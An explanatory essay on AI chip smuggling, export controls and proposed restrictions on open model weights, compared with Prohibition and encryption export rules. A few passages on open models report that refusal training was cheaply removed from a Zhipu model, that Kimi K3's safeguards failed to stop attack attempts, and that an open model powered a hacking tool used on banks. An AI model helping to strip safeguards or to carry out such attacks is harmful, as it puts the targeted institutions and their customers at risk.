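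According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the administration added conditions in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell China certain chips but not others. For example, chipmakers had to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and send chips to an outside laboratory to confirm that they were no more powerful than reported.

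The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters already needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies based in China, even if the chips were going to another country, but Chinese companies could generally rent computing power from data centers abroad. Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million on the government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s.

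The rule also requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. The details could change again, since this is an interim rule open to public comment until January 2027.

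### How Epoch AI estimated the smuggling

Like bootleggers, chip smugglers don't report their sales, so Epoch AI had to make two separate estimates, one of how many chips had left the lawful supply chain and one of how many had gone on sale in China.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed the alleged cases of diversion in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. These cases involved about 157,000 chips, with as much computing power as 282,000 H100s because many were newer models. Nearly 90% of that power came from two cases: the prosecution of people connected with the server maker Supermicro, and the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

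The second case is much less certain. *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive denied that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, so he had an interest in denying it, but missing chips could be in storage or at another site. Epoch AI said it was possible that none of them had reached China.

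It then had to allow for smuggling that nobody had discovered. In simplified form,

chips smuggled = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light.

The last number matters most, and there is little evidence for it. Epoch AI's central guess was that about 25 percent of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, though a note gives the upper end as 60. The table shows how much the answer depends on this guess, assuming for illustration that 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China.

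| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 |

Epoch AI ran this kind of calculation many times, each time drawing a random value for each uncertain number. The median result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and 90 percent of results fell between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made its second estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. In 2024, reporters from The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, each usually handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. If 75 sellers moved 1,600 chips each, they would have sold 120,000. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled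 chips went through these sellers, which would raise the total to about 146,000. Over both years, this method gave a middle estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates and gave more weight to the one for diversion because it rested on specific cases. It concluded that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

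Other estimates are similar. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS, and the ChinaTalk analyst started from CNAS's number for 2024, so an error in CNAS's work could have affected all three.

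Trade statistics provide separate evidence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that China records importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records sending there. Taiwan records the country it ships goods to, while China records the country where they were made. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China therefore counts it as Taiwanese, but Taiwan doesn't count it as a shipment to China. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export. But the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, about what a server full of AI chips costs.

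SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million of them. That would be above Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range, and the SemiAnalysis figure may include chips smuggled in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders can check the customs figures more easily than the total.

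### Half as much again for China

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, provide about a third of China's total computing power for AI. Legal imports and Chinese factories supplied the other two thirds, so smuggling raised the supply by about half. The smuggled chips provide only about 3 percent of the world's total.

The table repeats the calculation for the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range. It assumes that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal and domestic sources and that the world had 22 million, as Epoch AI's percentages imply.

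| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled H100-equivalents | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Increase in China's supply | 24% | 55% | 133% |
| Share of China's total | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| Share of the world's total | 1.3% | 3% | 7% |

The controls have failed badly if they were meant to keep advanced chips out of China altogether. They may have done fairly well if the aim was to keep China's share of the world's computing power small, because on the central estimate smuggling raised that share only from 5–6 percent to 8–9 percent. The smuggled chips together had about as much computing power as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did at the time. But xAI could use its chips together, while many Chinese buyers got theirs in small lots. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

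Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, so nobody can say whether the controls reduced China's supply by more than Prohibition reduced drinking.

### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution so far shows how the trade works. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Liaw co-founded an American server manufacturer and sat on its board, Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer." The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but all three men had worked with Supermicro, which is not a defendant and has cut ties with them.

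Prosecutors say the men worked with brokers who had customers in China and arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers in its own name. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the Southeast Asian company. A shipping firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The manufacturer received false documents stating that the Southeast Asian company was keeping the servers for its own use. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. In a few weeks of April and May 2025, at least $510 million worth went to China.

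The manufacturer had a compliance team to prevent this. When the team came to check the servers in August 2025, prosecutors say, it found a warehouse stocked with non-working replicas. The real servers were already in China. The conspirators allegedly had thousands of these dummies, and they used some of them again when the Commerce Department sent an inspector. Before that visit, a surveillance camera filmed Sun and another broker preparing the boxes. They used a hair dryer to loosen the labels and serial number stickers so they could move them to the dummies.

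Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. The guilty plea makes the general outline of the case more credible, but no jury has yet tested the evidence against Liaw and Chang or the $2.5 billion figure. Epoch AI allowed that only half the servers may have reached China.

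In a later case, the Department of Justice announced charges against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he used a similar method, with false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

### What chip smugglers have in common with bootleggers

The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case played much the same role as the perfume companies that bought industrial alcohol for bootleggers. Both needed something to show an inspector, either false papers for cologne or a warehouse full of dummy servers. American officials can trace a server further than Prohibition agents could trace alcohol, but they still have to find out what happened to it abroad.

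Chips, like whiskey during Prohibition, are also worth a lot relative to their size. CNAS describes an order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. Adjusted for inflation, one chip was worth about as much as a bootlegger's truckload of 100 gallons of whiskey in 1928. CNAS reports that some smugglers relabeled their shipments as tea or toys.

Profit margins are smaller for chips than they were for liquor, however. Epoch AI says smuggled servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who pays $100,000 per server must get at least half of them through to cover their cost if each sells for $200,000, or two-thirds if each sells for $150,000. The commission thought liquor smugglers could profit by landing one boatload in five, but a chip smuggler with that success rate would be ruined unless scarcity pushed the price much higher.

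Better enforcement might therefore deter chip smugglers more easily than it deterred bootleggers. But the authorities usually learn about a shipment after it has arrived. Epoch AI guesses that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and that figure includes cases that investigators pieced together months later, so smugglers probably lose far fewer than a quarter of their shipments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security is also small for its job. CNAS reported in 2025 that the bureau had a budget of $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcing export controls. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even though the bureau had taken on many new duties after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. CNAS estimated that smugglers made $140 million from just three deals reported in the press. The White House had asked Congress to raise the bureau's budget to $313 million.

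That $55 million is about 16 cents per American. The Prohibition Bureau cost 12 cents per American in 1930, or more than $2 in today's money. The comparison is a little unfair because the Bureau had to watch the whole country, while the chip enforcers mostly have to watch a few supply chains. But one inspector who can tell a real server from a dummy could save the government from losing hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, so it is hard to see a good reason to keep the force this small.

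Changes of policy have helped smugglers too. Smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China while the H20 restriction was in force between April and July 2025, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the government lifted the restriction, evidently because Chinese companies bought legal chips when they could. But a three-month ban gives brokers time to find suppliers and customers, and they can use these contacts again when the next ban comes.

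The government itself has disagreed about the policy. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the November rule followed divisions within the administration over how to regulate overseas sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which must enforce the rule, took the unusual step of attributing the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau's officials evidently wanted readers to know who had written the rule, though that doesn't prove they dislike it.

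### Nobody makes chips at home

The biggest difference from Prohibition is how the product is made. Bootleggers could quickly replace a seized still, but making advanced AI chips requires some of the most complicated factories in the world. If the government cut off every smuggling route, Chinese buyers could not make their own chips in small workshops.

China has its own chip industry, a kind of home production on a national scale. Huawei designs AI chips, and Chinese and Taiwanese factories have made them. But CNAS found that, of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Buyers preferred Nvidia's because they were faster, easier to get in large numbers and had better software. If Chinese chips improve enough, smuggling may decline because buyers no longer need it, and the controls would then have little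 effect.

A rule can also be applied faster when there are so few manufacturers. According to Korean press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, within about two weeks of the November rule Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. The Volstead Act had no comparable effect on the country's stills. The closest precedent is the industrial alcohol business in 1930, when the commission relied on the honesty of fewer than thirty large producers.

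Chips are also easier to trace than liquor. One bottle of whiskey looks like any other, and the evidence is gone once someone drinks it. Each chip can be identified individually and may run for years, so an investigator who catches one broker can use his records to find earlier sales. The serial number stickers in the Supermicro case were easy to move, but a chip's own identity is harder to fake.

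CNAS recommends adding software that would let an owner prove that a chip isn't in China. One way is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message from a computer whose location is known. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 2 milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometers away. A warehouse full of dummies would fail this test because they couldn't answer.

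The durability of chips also helps the smuggler's customer. A drinker needed a new bottle every week, so the bootlegger had to keep taking risks. A company that receives 2,000 chips can use them until they are obsolete, even if the police arrest the seller the next day. Catching smugglers after the chips have arrived therefore does less good than it would with liquor, except as a warning to others.

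Finally, the last stage of the trade is legal where it happens. Epoch AI notes that China doesn't forbid the resale of chips that the United States has restricted, and CNAS found 132 listings for them on three Chinese online marketplaces. Unlike a bootlegger, a shopkeeper in Shenzhen doesn't risk arrest by his own police for selling H100s, so the expected penalty falls almost entirely on the people who divert the chips from the lawful supply chain.

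The United States is the exporting country for AI chips, as Canada was for whisky during Prohibition. It has more control over the chips than it had over Canadian whisky because the main designer is an American company, but chips can still reach restricted buyers through other countries.

### Whose consent matters?

Under Prohibition, lack of consent mostly meant that Americans who wanted a drink didn't accept a law that bound them. The chip controls bind different people, who affect enforcement in different ways.

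Chinese buyers have no reason to accept the rules, which exist to hold their companies back. Their resistance creates the demand for smuggled chips. But they can't elect a Congress to repeal the controls, as American drinkers did in 1932. The Chinese government can retaliate, and Hindustan Times reports that American officials were preparing for a response to the November rule. Retaliation could persuade a president to give way, though the reason would be bargaining more than consent.

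The chip restrictions require hardly anything of the American public. An H100 costs about $40,000, by Alexander's figure, and very few households have wanted one. Nobody has to give up a habit or watch the police search a neighbor's kitchen, so a popular movement for repeal is unlikely. Public opinion matters mainly through Congress, which has recently wanted stricter enforcement. Senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The controls are still easier to drop than Prohibition was, because an agency can change its own rule without needing 36 states to ratify the change.

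The law binds chipmakers most directly. Nvidia loses sales, and it expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion from the H20 restriction, according to an earlier Reuters report that CNAS cites. Like the grape growers and corn sugar producers of the 1920s, it can obey the law and still profit when others break it. At the hearing, Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips to China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also said the company had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Two days earlier, he had told the House that national security must set the boundaries. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* contrasts his testimony with his past remarks.

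Whether Huang truly accepts the controls may not matter much. Nvidia is a large public company that can't hide and has much to lose from a prosecution or an angry Congress. Deterrence can work on such a company as it never did on thousands of bootleggers. It works less well on individuals inside a company. If the indictment is accurate, a Supermicro board member spent two years deceiving the company's compliance team to increase sales.

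CNAS suggests paying people to report such schemes, modeled on a securities fraud program in which an informant can receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalty. Several of the 2024 smuggling cases could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million, so an informant might have earned $20 million to $60 million. Few people at a Prohibition speakeasy had any reason to call the police, but a chance of $20 million would give a warehouse worker a reason to report smuggling even if he didn't care about the law.

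The consent of governments in the countries in between probably matters most. American officials can inspect a warehouse in Malaysia only if Malaysia lets them, so the United States depends on these governments much as the Prohibition Bureau depended on the states. The governments have reasons to be cautious about helping, because data centers bring investment and some of the best customers are Chinese. Some have helped. Singapore, for example, charged three men in 2025 over servers worth $390 million. But a government can cooperate in public while assigning very few people to the work, much as Illinois kept its strict prohibition law but stopped funding its enforcement.

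The United States has tried to get this help partly by threatening countries that refuse. In the November rule, it warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. The federal government could not have threatened New York this way when the state repealed its enforcement law in 1923. The threat may produce more inspections, but a government that acts only under pressure has little reason to look for smuggling that the Americans haven't noticed. The protests against the Diffusion Rule also suggest the threat has limits. The United States withdrew that rule within four months, before any country had to decide whether to help enforce it.

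### Would wider tracking affect everyone?

Some people want governments to know where every AI chip in the world is. The fullest version of this idea is Plan A, a proposal from a research group called the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would slow AI development together and use chip records to check that each was keeping its promises. Chip factories, large buyers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections. Anyone who wanted to resell chips would need permission.

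Alexander wrote his essay in reply to critics who called the plan an Orwellian dystopia. He separates the harm a regulation does directly from the harm that enforcing it can do. A ban on cocaine stops people from getting cocaine, but it has also led to violent police raids and drug cartels. Prohibition did both kinds of harm. Alexander thinks enforcing chip regulation would do little harm, because the rules would apply to a few big companies that already deal with inspectors.

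He compares chip restrictions to the rules on Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug that American law controls because it can be addictive. The factories that make it and the pharmacies that sell it register with the government and accept inspections. This causes a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but it has not created a police state. His rough guess is that chipmaking would go from about as regulated as the average industry to more regulated than 95 percent of industries. A chip expert he consulted gave a range from the 20th percentile to the 95th.

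Opponents of wide controls often contrast AI chips with uranium. A government can track uranium without troubling anyone who uses the electricity it produces, because the fuel stays in the power station. AI chips are useful for almost anything that computers do, including medical research and ordinary business, and opponents argue that nobody has found a technical way to detect the dangerous uses while keeping the others private. If so, supervising the chips closely would mean supervising everyone who relies on them. Opponents also worry that control over most of the world's computing power could help a government make itself impossible to remove.

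This view is compatible with some export controls and identity checks on buyers. The disagreement is mostly about how much the government would need to know. If it only needs to know who owns each chip and which building it is in, Alexander is right that the burden falls on a few firms. The buildings are large and few, so police don't have to search cars for servers the way Prohibition agents searched them for alcohol on the road from Detroit to Grand Rapids.

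But Plan A requires more than a list of addresses. Data centers that train AI would have to publish basic information about their work and let someone verify that they were running the programs they claimed. The chips would eventually contain software that let either government halt them. "Paperwork" is a poor description of that last power, because either government could cut off a hospital or newspaper that rented computing power and had no part in the decision. The controls in his own example also extend beyond the factory, since pharmacies record every sale of a controlled drug in a database that doctors can search.

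Renting chips makes the boundary harder to draw. The November rule requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers, because a Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia without moving it. A start-up in Brazil might have to say who its investors are before it can rent a large cluster. This is still a check on who the customer is, and the loss of privacy that opponents fear would be much greater if the data center also had to report what the customer is computing.

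Phones and laptops are a more distant concern. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could arrange in secret. But he accepts that this could change if consumer devices became much more numerous. The plan would then limit or tax their production, or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. These controls would affect ordinary consumers, and their consent would matter much more.

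## How far does the comparison hold for restrictions on model weights?

A ban on possessing certain model weights would be harder to enforce than Prohibition. Anyone who has the file can copy it in hours, and nobody can recall the copies. A ban on publishing new weights could be easier to enforce, because few companies can afford to train a leading model. But those companies are in several countries, and many of the best open-weight models come from China, where American law doesn't apply.

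### What a copy costs

Someone who supplies a copy of a model's weights still has the original, whereas a bootlegger who sold a quart of whiskey had to make or smuggle another one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The file takes up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight. The compressed file fits on a portable hard drive and downloads in about three hours over a fast connection.

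Making the first copy is expensive because it requires a large training run. In simplified form,

cost of n copies = cost of the training run + n × cost of copying.

If a training run costs $100 million and each copy of the weights costs $1, a million copies bring the total to only $101 million. Nearly all the money is spent before anyone else has the weights, which is also when the government has its best chance to intervene.

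Using a very large model is harder than copying it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 18 of them, costing $720,000 at $40,000 each, just to hold the compressed version of K3.1 Pro. Most people who want to use such a model therefore rent computing power, though many smaller open-weight models run on a laptop.

A ban on use could close the companies that run open models for customers, as Prohibition closed the legal breweries. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled in late March.

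But closing the legal business would do less good than it did with alcohol. Many drinkers were harming themselves or their families, so a one-third fall in drinking could prevent a lot of harm. The worst misuse of an AI model would probably come from a few criminals or hostile governments. A ban that stopped 95 percent of users but not those few would remove most of the benefits of open models and leave most of the danger.

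### Who would object?

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China released a joint report by their Republican chairmen on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The report examined three companies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognized the Moonshot model.

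Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading online library of open models over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are an imperfect measure of regular use, since one engineer may try six models and keep none. The number of paying customers would be an even worse measure, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and so left no sales records for an investigator to follow.

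These companies would resent a ban but could probably adapt to it. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. If an alternative is available, giving up a Chinese model is more like changing brands of beer than giving up beer. But the chairmen admit that no American open model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. In the latest ranking they reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

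Researchers and hobbyists would have more reason to disobey. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A ban on only the most powerful models would not affect such people, but a broad ban would make them offenders for doing something they saw nothing wrong with, like people who made wine at home under Prohibition. A government would find them even harder to catch than home winemakers, because files have no smell and take up no physical space.

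### Rules for contractors and rules for everyone

The House chairmen made 12 recommendations, which Smalley (2026) summarizes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They want to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the country to build American open-weight models and adopt an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Bot Mutiny adds that the restrictions would cover the government's own systems, with a narrow process for waivers. The chairmen did not propose a general ban, so a company could still use a Chinese model in work unrelated to the government.

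| Rule | Who must comply | How officials could find violations |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on federal systems and contract work | Agencies and contractors | Audits and contract paperwork |
| General ban on business use | Every company | Inspections, informants and data center records |
| Ban on possession | Anyone with a computer | Searches of private computers |
| Ban on publishing new weights | Developers and the sites that host their files | The weights appear online |

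A federal contractor agrees to the government's terms in return for money, and can decline the work if it dislikes them. The government can also punish a violation without a jury, by ending the contract. In this way the rule resembles the liquor licenses that followed Prohibition.

Contractors may still break the rule by accident. One that wrote software with Cursor's flagship model would have been using a Chinese base model without knowing it. The bill of materials is meant to prevent this, but it depends on suppliers being honest. The chairmen acknowledge that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

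Congress has considered narrow rules like this before. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill described by MeriTalk, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party unless the agencies got special approval. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government was relying on limits on its own purchases, technical defenses and support for American competitors.

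### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of American law

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in early November on Hugging Face, an American website. The US government could order Hugging Face to remove them, but Moonshot could post them on a Chinese site, and people who had already downloaded them would keep their copies.

The United States could stop its own companies from publishing weights, but this would do little while Chinese companies continued. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached. On December 3, the Chinese model K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, an American open model from Amazon, was 177 days behind. A ban on American releases alone would leave the stronger of these two models available.

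Huawei has announced that its own systems support K3.1 Pro, so running the model doesn't require American chips. The United States may have more influence over how China trains such models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If that is true, better enforcement of the chip ban might have delayed the model, but it could do nothing about the weights once Moonshot had published them.

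The Chinese government could do much more. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported in July that the government was weighing controls on model weights, and the House chairmen mention reports that it might restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. Whisky kept reaching the United States through other places after Canada stopped clearing liquor for export there, but a new model has far fewer possible sources. An agreement between China and the United States would cover most of the leading developers, at least until companies elsewhere caught up.

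### When encryption was a munition

The United States has tried to control the spread of a file before. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In the early 1990s, export law classed strong encryption software as a munition. Americans could use any encryption software at home, but they needed a State Department license to send strong versions abroad. The department readily approved mass-market programs only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

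A 40-bit key is one of about 1.1 trillion possible numbers, and each extra bit doubles that count. In 1995 a French computer scientist needed eight days and about 120 workstations to find the 40-bit key that protected a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser. Netscape sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys, and finding one of those would have taken the same computers far longer than the age of the universe.

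By then strong encryption had already spread abroad. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. He gave it to friends, who posted it online, and people in other countries soon had copies. Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether he had illegally exported a munition. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and charging him would not have recovered the copies already abroad.

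The rules also treated the same information differently depending on its form. The State Department let an engineer named Philip Karn export a cryptography textbook, but refused him a license to export a disk containing the book's computer code. PGP's developers took advantage of this difference by publishing the program's source code as a set of books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

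Other opponents went to court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional, and in 1999 an appeals court agreed, two to one. The court then withdrew its opinion so more judges could hear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, while leaving room for some regulation. The Supreme Court never decided the question.

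Software companies did at least as much as the courts to end the controls. They complained that foreign competitors were taking their sales, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. President Clinton had moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996, and his administration relaxed the limits in stages. From January 2000, companies could sell ordinary products of any strength to most of the world after a government review, and people could post source code online if they notified the government. The office in charge, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, also runs the chip controls.

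Encryption software is a closer precedent for weights than liquor, because people could copy it for almost nothing and foreigners could supply it too. Like Prohibition, the export controls on encryption partly worked. Most people abroad used whatever encryption came with their browser, so for years much of their online traffic had weak protection. But criminals and foreign governments with secrets to hide could easily get PGP.

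The encryption precedent is also misleading in two other ways. One skilled programmer could write strong encryption from a textbook, but nobody can recreate K3.1 Pro from a description without a large training run. Limits on first release could therefore delay powerful models for longer than the export controls delayed encryption. Lifting those controls was also less risky than lifting limits on model weights would be. Strong encryption makes some police work harder, but it mostly protects the people who use it, including anyone who shops online. A model that can break into computers may harm people who never downloaded it.

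The free-speech argument is weaker for weights too. Judges protected source code largely because programmers use it to share ideas. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way, so a court might treat weights more like a machine than an essay. But researchers publish weights so others can study them, and a judge could find that this deserves protection. A ban on publishing weights would probably be challenged in court whatever the public thought of it.

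### The case for restriction

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, suspend an account or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once other people have the weights. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warned that the hacking capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

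Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo this training. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu originally refused about 95 percent of the time, and reducing that to between 3 and 6 percent cost an estimated $4,400. TechInformed reports that when British and American evaluators tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, its original safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to attack software.

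As an example of the harm, the House chairmen cite break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The provider of a closed model would have had a chance to notice and cut off access, though the attacker might still have succeeded.

The risk also depends on how much a new release adds to what criminals already have. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the AI Security Institute's finding that two leading open models had hacking skills similar to those of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open model Kimi K3 was still much weaker at some hard tasks. Given 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites, it never took control, while the strongest comparison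 models succeeded with an average of 20.

When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, waiting has some value because a company can publish weights later but can't take them back if the model proves dangerous. If it waits six months and the model turns out to be harmless, users have lost six months of access. But the same argument could justify waiting indefinitely, so a rule based on it needs a test that a model can pass.

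### The case against restriction

Open models give companies an alternative to the few firms that sell access to closed ones. Mozilla put the price of the best open model at 60 percent of the leading closed model's in September 2026, with scores only slightly lower. Without that competition, the closed developers could charge more. Security officials worry that a downloaded model can't be taken back, but this also protects honest users, who can keep using the model if its developer later raises prices or changes terms.

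Outsiders can also study an open model more closely. An independent developer recognized Moonshot's work inside Cursor, and researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. But this scrutiny is limited because open-weight models rarely come with everything needed to rebuild them. None of the sixteen major releases that Mozilla examined included the full recipe for its training data.

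The broadest objection is that restricting weights would concentrate power. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture to a Harvard class on AI safety, Lambert (2026) asked who should control what could become the most powerful tool humanity has ever built. If only a few companies are allowed to hold the weights of the best models, those companies and the governments that supervise them can decide who may use AI and for what. Someone who distrusts them won't accept the rule merely because Congress passed it properly, and may see spreading the weights as a public service, as many PGP users saw spreading that software.

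This objection is strongest against a broad ban on open models. A rule that delayed only models able to help with a few specified dangers, such as breaking into banks, would give officials less power, and the people subject to it would be more likely to accept it. It would also be easier to enforce than a ban on possession, which would require intrusive searches and still miss the people most determined to do harm.

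### Removing the dangerous skills

Some measures work whether or not users accept them. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a model never learns some of what a criminal wants from it. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks before training K3.1 Pro, and Constantin reports the results on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
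|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering out dangerous material doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the model still solved more than twice as many as K3, so the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. This is probably because exploiting software draws on ordinary programming skills, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Filtering might work better for a subject that overlaps less with everyday work.

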